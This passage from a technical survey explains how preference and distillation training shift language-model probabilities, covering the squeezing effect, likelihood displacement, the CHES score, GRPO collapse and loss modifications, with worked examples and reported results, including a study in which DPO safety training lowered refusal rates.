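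Xie and colleagues compared TARGET-SFT with SFT, with $-p$ and with conventional distillation, which mixes the teacher's distribution and the one-hot target in fixed proportions. TARGET-SFT had the best average in all ten combinations of student and dataset. Three of them show how much the other methods' fortunes varied:

| Student and training text | Before | SFT | −p | Distillation | TARGET-SFT |
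|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath-CoT | 14.92 | 16.72 | 32.94 | 30.83 | 38.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenR1-Math | 15.76 | 40.55 | 32.20 | 47.36 | 49.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical reasoning | 22.55 | 47.41 | 38.60 | 41.86 | 47.73 |

The middle row is another exception to the capability continuum, since a strong mathematics model did better with SFT than with $-p$. The last row differs from the near-tie that Li and colleagues found with the same student and medical dataset, where $-p$ scored 45.89%. They used a lower learning rate for that student and a different way of sampling answers, so the ranking of losses is sensitive to such choices. TARGET-SFT's lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.2 to about five points. In most of the experiments, the teacher was the instruction-tuned version of the student's own base model, and the target text came from existing datasets.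 The results therefore don't show how well the method works when a much larger teacher has written the text.

In on-policy distillation, a token's score is commonly the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the student's. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) examines how this score can mislead when used alone. A token with probability 0.08 under the student and 0.8 under the teacher gets the same score as one with 0.0001 under the student and 0.001 under the teacher, because both ratios are ten. The teacher would probably have written the first token itself, but neither model would normally write the second.

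The experiment trained the student only on the 10% to 20% of tokens with the highest scores. It then replaced the selected tokens that had a probability of at most 1% under both models with the next-highest-scoring tokens outside that group. The student learned faster and reached a higher accuracy than with the original selection, and it also did better than when the same number of tokens were replaced at random. An unlikely token thus seems most useful when the teacher gives it a high probability in absolute terms. But a teacher also gives high probabilities to its habitual phrasing, so a connecting word it often uses can meet this criterion as easily as the step that solves the problem.

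## What happens when training pushes down an unlikely response

Unlike SFT, preference learning directly lowers the probability of a dispreferred response. If that response is already unlikely under the student model, this can also lower the probability of almost every other response, including good ones, and shift it to whatever was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect.

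### Pushing down a single token

Training pushes a token down by reversing the sign of the SFT update. The token's logit falls in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the push gets stronger as the token becomes less likely. Every other logit rises in proportion to its own token's probability.

Suppose the student chooses among four tokens, training can move each logit freely, and the step size is 1. Pushing down token D, which has a probability of 0.01, changes the four logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. Pushing down token A instead changes them by −0.30, +0.20, +0.09 and +0.01. The softmax then gives these probabilities:

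| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

D's probability was only 0.01, yet pushing it down raised A's probability by 0.10. More than nine tenths of that increase came from B and C. Their logits rose, but A's rose more, and because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, B and C lost probability.

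A small step changes a token's log-probability by the change in its logit minus the probability-weighted average change across all logits. If training pushes down token $y$ with step size $\eta$, any other token $i$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta \log p(i) \approx \eta\Big[\,p(i) + p(y) - \sum_v p(v)^2\Big]$$

Token $i$ gains probability only if its own probability plus that of the pushed-down token exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.538 in this example. When training pushes down D, only A gains, because only A has a probability above 0.528. When training pushes down A, every other token gains, because A's probability of 0.70 already exceeds 0.538.

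The sum of the squared probabilities approaches 1 as the distribution concentrates on one token. Squeezing is therefore strongest when the student is confident and the token being pushed down is unlikely. This combination is common with text from another model. If all tokens start out equally likely, the others gain equally. Ren and Sutherland prove that when only the output layer is trained, the most likely token other than the one pushed down gains probability at any step size.

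They also simulated such a model with 50 possible outputs, a few much more likely than the rest. Pushing down the most likely output moved its probability to the other likely ones. Pushing down an output with a probability of about 0.00001 moved probability to the most likely output, and even the next most likely outputs lost much of their probability.

### How one update changes other responses

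In a real model the same parameters produce every prediction, so an update on one input $x_u$ also changes the predictions for another input $x_o$. Ren and Sutherland split this change into three factors:

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) = -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $G$ is the gradient on the logits, which gives the direction and strength of the update at $x_u$. $K$ determines how that update changes the logits at $x_o$. It is the product of two matrices that describe how the logits at $x_o$ and at $x_u$ respond to the parameters, and it is large when they respond similarly. $A$ turns the resulting logit changes into changes in log-probability by subtracting their weighted average. In the four-token example, $K$ was the identity matrix, and B and C lost probability because of the subtraction in $A$.

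For text, each input is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the formula sums the contributions from every position in the training response. Learning one answer can therefore also raise the probability of a paraphrase that never appears in the training data.

The formula describes a single update. To explain a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that an example's relative influence on other examples stays fairly stable. $K$ may change, as long as the examples that influence each other most at the start still do so later. They tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The size of $K$ changed a lot, but the ranking of digits by their influence on one another was fairly steady after about 30 passes through the data. Calculating $K$ for a language model would have taken too much computation, so they estimated a lower bound on it from the observed changes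 in probability, and this was also fairly stable.

The proofs about squeezing require stronger assumptions. They apply to one token at a time, with the model's internal features fixed, and include only the downward push, which DPO never applies alone.

### Where the two halves of DPO cancel

The upward and downward halves of the DPO gradient carry the same weight, $w = \beta(1-\sigma(m))$, where $m$ is the expression inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss. Write $c^+$ for the prompt and the tokens that precede a position in the preferred response, and $c^-$ for the same in the dispreferred response. The gradients on the logits are

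$$w\big[p(\cdot \mid c^+) - e_{y^+}\big] \quad\text{and}\quad -w\big[p(\cdot \mid c^-) - e_{y^-}\big]$$

where $e_y$ is the one-hot distribution on the next token of each response. If the two contexts are the same, both gradients act on the same logits and their sum is

$$w\,(p - e_{y^+}) - w\,(p - e_{y^-}) = w\,(e_{y^-} - e_{y^+})$$

The softmax terms cancel, so the update raises the logit of the preferred token, lowers that of the dispreferred token by the same amount, and leaves the other logits unchanged. If C is the preferred token and D the dispreferred one in the earlier example, with $\eta w = 1$, the probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.61, 0.17, 0.21 and 0.003. The update does not squeeze probability into A. A and B each lose 13% of their probability, and C's more than doubles.

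After the first token where the two responses differ, their contexts differ too. In an example from Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the preferred response begins "I think" and the dispreferred one "I don't believe". At the first word the two gradients cancel completely, because both responses have the same token. At the second word the contexts are still the same but the tokens differ, so only the softmax terms cancel. From the third word on, the update at each position of the dispreferred response is a pure push-down. If two 100-token responses differ from the first token, this happens at 99 positions.

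Some cancellation can remain, because different contexts may still have similar features. If only the output layer trains, the change in the logits at any context $o$ is

$$\Delta z_o = \eta w\Big[\sum_k \langle h_o, h_k^+\rangle\,(e_{y_k^+} - p_k^+) \;-\; \sum_k \langle h_o, h_k^-\rangle\,(e_{y_k^-} - p_k^-)\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the feature vector from which the output layer computes the logits, $p_k$ is the student's distribution at position $k$, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ denotes an inner product. The softmax terms cancel fully where $h_k^+$ and $h_k^-$ are equal, and they cancel less as the two vectors differ more.

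Ren tested whether squeezing still occurs with this pairing, using a model with a 16-token vocabulary that predicts each token from only the previous one. The preferred and dispreferred sequences were random and equally long. Training on the preferred sequences alone flattened the model's distributions, but also pushing down the dispreferred sequences with equal strength made the distributions more peaked. Ren's explanation is that pushing up spreads probability over many different targets, whereas pushing down different targets always moves probability to the same leading token.

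### Where the probability goes in real models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with 500 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of up to 14 kinds of response. These included both responses in the prompt's preference pair, ChatGPT's paraphrases of each, answers to other questions, unrelated English sentences and scrambled words.

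During SFT, the average log-probability of the preferred response rose steadily, from about −130 to −90 in one run. That of its paraphrases rose slightly at first and then fell, while that of scrambled text fell from the start. DPO lowered the log-probability of every kind of response tracked, although the preferred response often rose briefly at first. The differences between responses still matched the theory. The preferred response fell more slowly than its paraphrases, the dispreferred response fell faster than its paraphrases, and the gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses kept widening.

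The missing probability went to the student's top choices. At each position in the preferred response, Ren and Sutherland took the token the student found most likely after the preceding words, and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the training data), faster than the log-probability of the preferred response rose under SFT. These top choices need not form a sentence, because each one follows the words of the preferred response rather than the previous top choice. The total therefore measures how sharp the student's distributions have become, but gives little information about what the student would write. The total also rose when Ren repeated the measurement after scrambled words.

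Another experiment gave the student zero, one or ten epochs of SFT on the preferred responses, then ran DPO at the same learning rate. The longer the SFT, the faster the probabilities of the tracked responses fell during DPO, as the single-token inequality predicts. Long SFT sharpens the student's distributions and eventually makes the dispreferred responses less likely. Because both change together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

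### Training on the dispreferred response first

If squeezing comes from pushing down unlikely text, making that text more likely beforehand should weaken the squeezing. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running SFT on both the preferred and dispreferred responses, then running DPO as usual. The total for the student's top choices fell sharply when DPO began, because the dispreferred tokens were now among them. The other responses lost probability more slowly than in the standard pipeline.

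The comparison of the two pipelines used Qwen1.5-1.8B and 1,000 test questions from Anthropic-HH. Two judge models chose between the answers, and the table gives the share won by the student that had also trained on the dispreferred responses.

| DPO epochs | Judge: GPT-3.5-Turbo | Judge: Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

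The extra SFT made the answers slightly worse before DPO, as expected from training on worse text, but better after DPO, although the two judges differ considerably on how much better. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the falling curves, because the experiment changes the supposed cause and the predicted effect follows. But the extra SFT also shows the student twice as many responses, which may explain part of the gain.

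The comparison left out degenerate answers, in which the student repeats itself. One student thanked the user repeatedly, and another produced a long series of questions beginning "What if it makes you". Squeezing is a plausible explanation, because as the most likely token at each position gains probability, sampling is less likely to move on from a phrase that has begun to repeat. Both pipelines produced such answers, but Ren and Sutherland found them less common after the extra SFT.

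The remedy suits pairs in which the dispreferred response is only slightly worse. Ren warns against it when that response contains inappropriate material, because the student would first learn to write such material and DPO might not fully undo that training. Ren suggests training on a range of acceptable alternative answers instead. The problem is especially difficult in safety training, where the dispreferred response may be the harmful one.

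On-policy pairs avoid much of the squeezing without this step. When the student wrote the dispreferred response itself, most of its tokens are likely, so training pushes each logit only weakly and the lost probability spreads to the alternatives, as it did when training pushed down token A. This may be one reason one student in Huang and Goyal's experiments gained much more from its own pairs, though another did not. Ren and Sutherland suspect that on-policy training has benefits beyond reducing squeezing.

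A fixed set of pairs also becomes less on-policy during training, because DPO keeps making the dispreferred responses less likely. The weight $w$ shrinks as the gap between the responses widens, but this only partly compensates. With $\beta$ at 0.1, widening the gap by 10 nats reduces $w$ from 0.05 to 0.027, so the pair still has about half its original weight.

### Curvature and a cheaper remedy

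*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes squeezing in terms of curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the logits change. Along a single logit, the curvature of the SFT loss is $p(1-p)$. In the four-token example, it is 0.21 for A and only 0.0099 for D. Curvature is high in directions that trade probability between likely tokens, and low along an unlikely token's logit because moving that logit barely changes any probability.

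Let $g = p - e_y$ be the logit gradient, which Luo and colleagues call the residual, and let $H$ be the curvature matrix, $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. With fixed features of squared length $\mu$, one step of gradient descent gives

$$g_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta\mu H)\, g_t$$

Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the step multiplies the residual by $1-\eta\mu\lambda$, so ordinary training shrinks the residual fastest in directions of high curvature, where $\lambda$ is large. A push-down reverses the sign of $\eta$. The factor becomes $1+|\eta|\mu\lambda$, and the residual grows fastest in those same directions. As a result, trying to lower D mainly moves probability between the likely tokens.

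Luo and colleagues counter this growth with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes the gradient after moving the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. For a push-down, SAM with the right sign changes the growth factor to

$$1+|\eta|\mu(\lambda - |\tilde\rho|\lambda^2)$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is the scaled length of the move. The added term slows growth most where curvature is highest. Standard DPO code gets the sign right automatically, because it reverses the objective for the dispreferred response and keeps the learning rate positive.

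Full SAM nearly doubles the computation in each step. Luo and colleagues recommend logits-SAM, a version that moves only the output layer, which holds 4.6% of the parameters in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B. It adds 2–3% to the training time. With Pythia-2.8B, it raised DPO's win rate against the human-preferred responses from 56.4% to 60.5% on Anthropic-HH and from 34.8% to 36.6% on a summarization dataset. With Mistral-7B, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 19.0% to 23.1%. In a test of whether Gemma-2B-IT refuses harmful requests, DPO alone lowered the refusal rate on unseen prompts from 72.3% to 70.8%, while DPO with logits-SAM raised it to 75.4%.

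The gains depend on the length of the move. When it was ten times the best length, the win rate on the summarization dataset fell to 29.9%, below that of plain DPO. SAM often improves generalization in ordinary supervised training too, so better answers don't show that curvature was the problem. Runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B provide more direct evidence, because SAM raised the probability of preferred responses and stopped the most likely responses from gaining probability. Luo and colleagues treat squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing, but a preferred response can also lose probability because it resembles the dispreferred one.

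### The same push in reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method in which the student writes several responses to each question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The responses are on-policy, so the theory predicts little squeezing. But Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that correct responses often gained very little probability and sometimes lost some, which they call lazy likelihood displacement.

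Researchers tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics questions. Each model wrote eight responses per question, and the researchers kept only the questions that received both correct and incorrect responses. For each of these, they made a single GRPO update, measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses, and reset the model before the next question. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct responses became less likely on a substantial share of the questions. When the researchers removed the part of the update that pushes down incorrect responses, the log-probability of correct responses rose much more, in many cases several times as much.

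The questions with the smallest gains tended to have incorrect responses that were nearly right. Some contained mostly sound reasoning, and others reached the right answer but put it in the wrong format. GRPO penalizes every token of such a response equally, including tokens in steps that also appear in the correct responses. Deng and colleagues reduced the penalty on the tokens that most held back correct responses, which improved mathematics scores in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

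Removing all downward pushes is not a good solution. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training on correct responses alone gave an average score 1.3% lower than ordinary GRPO, and on some questions it raised the probability of the correct responses by less. Squeezing can help when a correct response is already likely, because pushing down an incorrect response can then move probability to the correct one.

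The damage is much greater when the student uses a search engine. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching in several rounds. With plain GRPO, the reward fell to zero within 300 steps in all four. In the run they describe in detail, the probability of correct responses stayed flat, then declined from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising. After that the probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training failed. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the probability of correct responses on more than half of the questions tested.

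Two features of search make the problem worse. First, correct and incorrect responses often begin alike. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of incorrect responses retrieved the same documents as the first search in a correct one. Second, the search results come from outside the model, and the text the student generates after them becomes less likely with each round of search. So training can push down unlikely text even when the student writes its own responses.

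In these runs, though, the distributions became much flatter before the collapse, and the models began to write random tokens. This doesn't look like the squeezing in the four-token example, which makes distributions sharper. The distributions may have flattened because many of the pushes still fell on likely tokens, and pushing down a likely token spreads its probability over the others.

To prevent the collapse, Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when one of the student's actions, such as a search query, becomes less likely in a response that scored at least the group average. Within that action, the penalty covers only the tokens that lost probability. A weight of 0.2 prevented the collapse, while a weight of 0.01 delayed it from about step 200 to step 220. This is fairly good evidence that the falling probabilities contribute to the collapse, although the penalty also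 limits how far each update can move the model. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 48.0% accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 35.0% for the best plain GRPO checkpoint before the collapse.

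## When the preferred response becomes less likely

Good responses can lose probability in DPO as well as in reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues formally define likelihood displacement as training that lowers both the loss on the training pairs and the average log-probability of their preferred responses. The lost probability must go to other responses. Displacement is benign if these are about as good as the preferred response, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as responses that mean the opposite.

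### One prompt and one token

Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large numbers of training pairs, long responses or the SFT that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by training on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompts were questions about whether the model would make a given statement. After brief SFT on 1,000 such prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one of them. They did this ten times for each pair of tokens, with different prompts, and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

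| Student | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall in the preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained | Preferred token at step 100, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes | rarely among the top gainers |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah | +0.84 |
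| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none | not among the top gainers |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | +0.86 |

The largest fall, in Llama-3-8B, was benign. Nearly all of the probability that "Yes" lost went to lowercase "yes" and to versions with a space in front, which are separate tokens. The catastrophic cases came from pairs with similar meanings. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 0.40 in the first five steps. The rise was temporary, and by step 25 most of the probability had moved to other spellings of "no".

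Each fall in the table is the largest between any two training steps, so the first number may not be the starting probability. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.53 in the first five steps before it collapsed. In four of the six settings, the preferred token was more likely at step 100 than at the start, so by the definition above these runs show a temporary dip rather than displacement. The other two settings show that a preferred token can fall almost to zero with one prompt, one-token responses and a model of 8 billion parameters. Preferred tokens also lost probability in models trained without SFT, and under IPO, a preference loss that replaces DPO's sigmoid with a squared error.

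### Why separating two similar tokens can lower both

A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden state $h$, which the network computes from the prompt, and the token's row $W_z$ in the output matrix. If training changes only the output matrix, the softmax terms for the preferred and dispreferred tokens cancel in DPO. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token then never loses probability in this one-token setting, so the squeezing effect alone cannot explain the results.

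Training also moves the hidden state, and DPO moves it in the direction $d = W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. The logit of every token $z$ changes in proportion to $\langle W_z, d\rangle$, and subtracting the average change gives the change in log-probability:

$$\Delta \log p(z) \;\propto\; \langle W_z, d\rangle - \sum_v p(v)\,\langle W_v, d\rangle$$

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, each with a two-dimensional vector, and the student trains to prefer "No" over "Never". The direction $d$ is (1, 0.2) − (1.2, 0) = (−0.2, 0.2), and the average logit change is −0.122.

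| Token | Vector | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0.2) | 0.8 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Never (dispreferred) | (1.2, 0) | 0.1 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| Yes | (−1, 0.5) | 0.1 | +0.30 | +0.42 |

"Never" falls faster than "No", so the gap between them widens and the loss goes down as intended. But both words become less likely, and "Yes" becomes more likely. The two negative words both have a large first coordinate, and that of "Never" is slightly larger, so the hidden state moves away from that coordinate and toward "Yes".

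The example leaves out updates to the output matrix, which always make the preferred token more likely. With these numbers, they would more than reverse the fall if the matrix and the hidden state trained at the same rate. In a real model, all the earlier layers also move the hidden state, so the hidden state's effect can be larger.

Measurements of real output matrices fit the explanation. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the "No" vector and a perpendicular component of length 3.14. Training to prefer "No" over "Never" therefore moves the hidden state mostly perpendicular to the "No" vector. The perpendicular component was also larger for the other five pairs.

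### The CHES score

In longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden states at every position. Let $h_k^+$ be the hidden state from which the student predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h_k^-$ the same for the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues show that the change in the preferred response's log-probability includes the terms

$$\sum_{k,k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\langle h_k^+, h_{k'}^+\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\langle h_k^+, h_{k'}^-\rangle$$

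Each coefficient $\alpha$ lies between −2 and 2 and measures how similar the student's prediction errors are at the two positions. On average, over 69% of the coefficients were positive across the three models and two datasets. Replacing them all with 1 and reversing the sign gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^+,\; \sum_{k'} h_{k'}^- \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^+ \Big\|^2$$

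To compute the score, we add up each response's hidden states into one total vector. We then compare how far the dispreferred total extends in the direction of the preferred total with the length of the preferred total. The score is positive if the dispreferred total extends further, negative if it falls short, and zero if the two responses are identical. A higher score predicts more displacement.

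The score therefore depends on length as well as content. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states of the two responses were positive, so each extra token in the dispreferred response tends to raise the score. In one of the highest-scoring pairs, both responses answer an arithmetic problem, but the preferred answer has 210 tokens and the dispreferred one has 425. One of the lowest-scoring pairs consists of a 508-token recipe and a 16-token reply that contains no recipe. A length-normalized version of the score averages the hidden states instead of summing them.

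To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in a dataset, then took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking: the lowest, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest. They trained a separate copy of the model on each group. The groups' order by score exactly matched their order by degree of displacement. Preferred responses gained probability in the low-scoring groups and lost a lot of it in the high-scoring ones.

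Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement. The preferred responses gained probability in almost every group ranked this way. The inner product of the two responses' final hidden states did no better. These comparisons support the CHES score over simpler measures of similarity. But the test used the version of the score without length normalization, so it doesn't show how much of the ordering came from shared content rather than from long dispreferred responses.

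### Safety training that lowered refusal rates

Displacement matters in practice when the responses that gain probability are harmful. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They used 435 requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe prompts, and kept 15% for testing. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If the labels differed, the refusal was preferred. If they matched, a reward model chose the preferred response.

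Both models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The test requests showed similar drops. The models now complied with some requests that they had refused in both original responses. Choosing the preferred response at random in pairs of the same kind gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals did not cause the drop.

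The researchers compared three remedies. The first added an SFT term, $-\lambda \log p_S(y^+ \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The third replaced the models' own responses with "gold" responses from SORRY-Bench, which various other models had written and people had labelled.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT: preferred log-probability | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: preferred log-probability | Refusal rate |
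|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO, lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger rise than with the SFT term |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |

Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did, even though the researchers had chosen the weight $\lambda$ to give the highest refusal rate on the training requests. The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs, and keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well. Training on so few pairs might explain why the refusal rate didn't drop, but probably not why it rose.

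The preferred responses still became much less likely after filtering, so refusals can improve even when displacement occurs. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. A student that learns from these mixed pairs can make its original refusal less likely and still refuse in different words. A pair of two refusals contains no compliant response for training to make less likely.

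These results matter for the question of unlikely text because the failure came from on-policy pairs. The model had written both responses itself, so neither was unlikely for it at the start. Separate runs provide the clearest evidence that similarity was responsible. Training only on pairs in which both responses were refusals still lowered the refusal rate, as training on the whole set did. Training only on pairs with two non-refusals also lowered it, but this is less surprising because the preferred response complied.

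The gold pairs show that text from other models doesn't always cause displacement, but not that such text is safer in general. Every gold pair consisted of one refusal and one non-refusal, so the gold pairs differed from the models' own pairs in content as well as origin. Training on them also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the rate used for the models' own pairs. A developer who replaced on-policy pairs with pairs of similar refusals from another model might see the same failure.

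### When the two gradients overlap

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe displacement through gradients across all the parameters. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, and let $w$ be the weight that DPO gives the pair. After a small step of size $\eta$,

$$\Delta \log p(y^+) \approx \eta w\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big)$$

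$$\Delta \log p(y^-) \approx \eta w\big(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

The change in each response depends on the gradient of the other, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The gap between the two log-probabilities never shrinks in this approximation, but both can move in the same direction. Three examples, in units of $\eta w$, show the possible outcomes:

| Length of $g^+$ | Length of $g^-$ | Cosine of the angle between them | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
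|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | +2 | −14 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 | −2 | −10 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 | +10 | +2 |

The preferred response becomes less likely when the cosine between $g^+$ and $g^-$ is greater than $\|g^+\|/\|g^-\|$. The CHES account is a special case of this condition. If we count only the gradients for the output matrix and set all the coefficients $\alpha$ to 1, $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^+\|^2$ is exactly the CHES score.

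An unlikely dispreferred response usually has a long gradient, so less overlap is enough to meet the condition and make the preferred response less likely. If a stronger model wrote the preferred response and the student wrote the dispreferred one, the preferred response probably has the longer gradient, which keeps its probability from falling. However, the dispreferred response may then become more likely too, as in the last row of the table, which would be a problem if that response were harmful.

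During training, the gradient of the preferred response tends to shrink as that response becomes more likely, while the gradient of the dispreferred response grows as that response becomes less likely. The probability of the preferred response can therefore rise at first and fall later, as it did for "Yes" in Llama-3-8B.

On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, Yuan and colleagues found that the preferred and dispreferred summaries both became more likely overall in Mistral-7B and both became less likely in Llama-3-8B. The researchers are most concerned about pairs in which a strong model wrote the preferred response, because the student is meant to produce that response more often. A widening gap between the likelihoods of the two responses doesn't show whether the student will do so.

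In a simplified setting, they also prove that the overlap between the gradients grows as the responses share more tokens. The overlap can be large for whole responses even when it is small or negative for individual tokens. They therefore suggest concentrating the update on selected tokens, or dividing each gradient by its norm. With both norms equal to 1, the first formula becomes one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is never negative, so the preferred response no longer becomes less likely.

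In a small experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one update on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. Responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. In the same way, making a dispreferred response less likely could also make the preferred response less likely if the two are similar.

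### Changing the loss

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can reduce the DPO loss by driving the dispreferred response's probability to zero, regardless of the preferred response's probability. The loss is also steeper with respect to the smaller of the two probabilities. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.1 and the dispreferred one 0.001, the loss is 100 times as steep with respect to the dispreferred response's probability.

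Yan and colleagues (2024) based their analysis of DPO's "3D-properties" on this imbalance. The three properties are a drastic drop in the likelihood of the dispreferred response, a degradation of learning into mere suppression of responses, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the training data. The analysis adds a reason suppression may come to dominate as training continues. But, as in SFT, the steep slope alone does not produce a large update, because the logit gradient stays bounded.

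DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty for displacement inside the loss. With $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the logarithms of the two fractions in the DPO loss, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r^+ - r^- - \lambda \max(0, -r^+)\,]\big)$$

Yuan and colleagues explain that DPO-Positive behaves exactly like DPO when the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. Below that level, the preferred response's log-ratio counts $1+\lambda$ times. For a 10-nat gap between the two responses' log-ratios and $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO gives a loss of 0.31 whether the preferred response gained 5 nats or lost 5. With $\lambda$ at 5, DPO-Positive also gives 0.31 in the first case but 1.70 in the second. In the second case, training makes the preferred response more likely unless the overlap between the gradients exceeds $(1+\lambda)\|g^+\|^2$.

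*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead weakens the downward push on the dispreferred response by multiplying $r^-$ by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. The preferred response's change is then proportional to $\|g^+\|^2 - f\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$, and the dispreferred response's change to $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - f\|g^-\|^2$. In the second row of the gradient table, a factor of 0.5 turns the preferred response's change from −2 into +1. But the dispreferred response then falls by only 2, and the gap grows by 3 instead of 8.

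DPO-Shift thus makes explicit a trade-off between keeping the preferred response likely and separating the two responses. For Llama-3-8B after SFT, the researchers found a positive overlap in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so a smaller factor would make the preferred response more likely in most pairs. It would also narrow the gap between the two responses in 81.7% of pairs. They recommend a factor close to 1 and report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

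Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to a different cause. The DPO loss comes from a problem in which the student maximizes a reward while a KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model. They prove that the same loss also follows when the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. For each of these responses, the penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, where $t$ is the response's probability divided by its reference probability, and is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best solution to this second problem cuts every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, to 37% of its reference probability or less.

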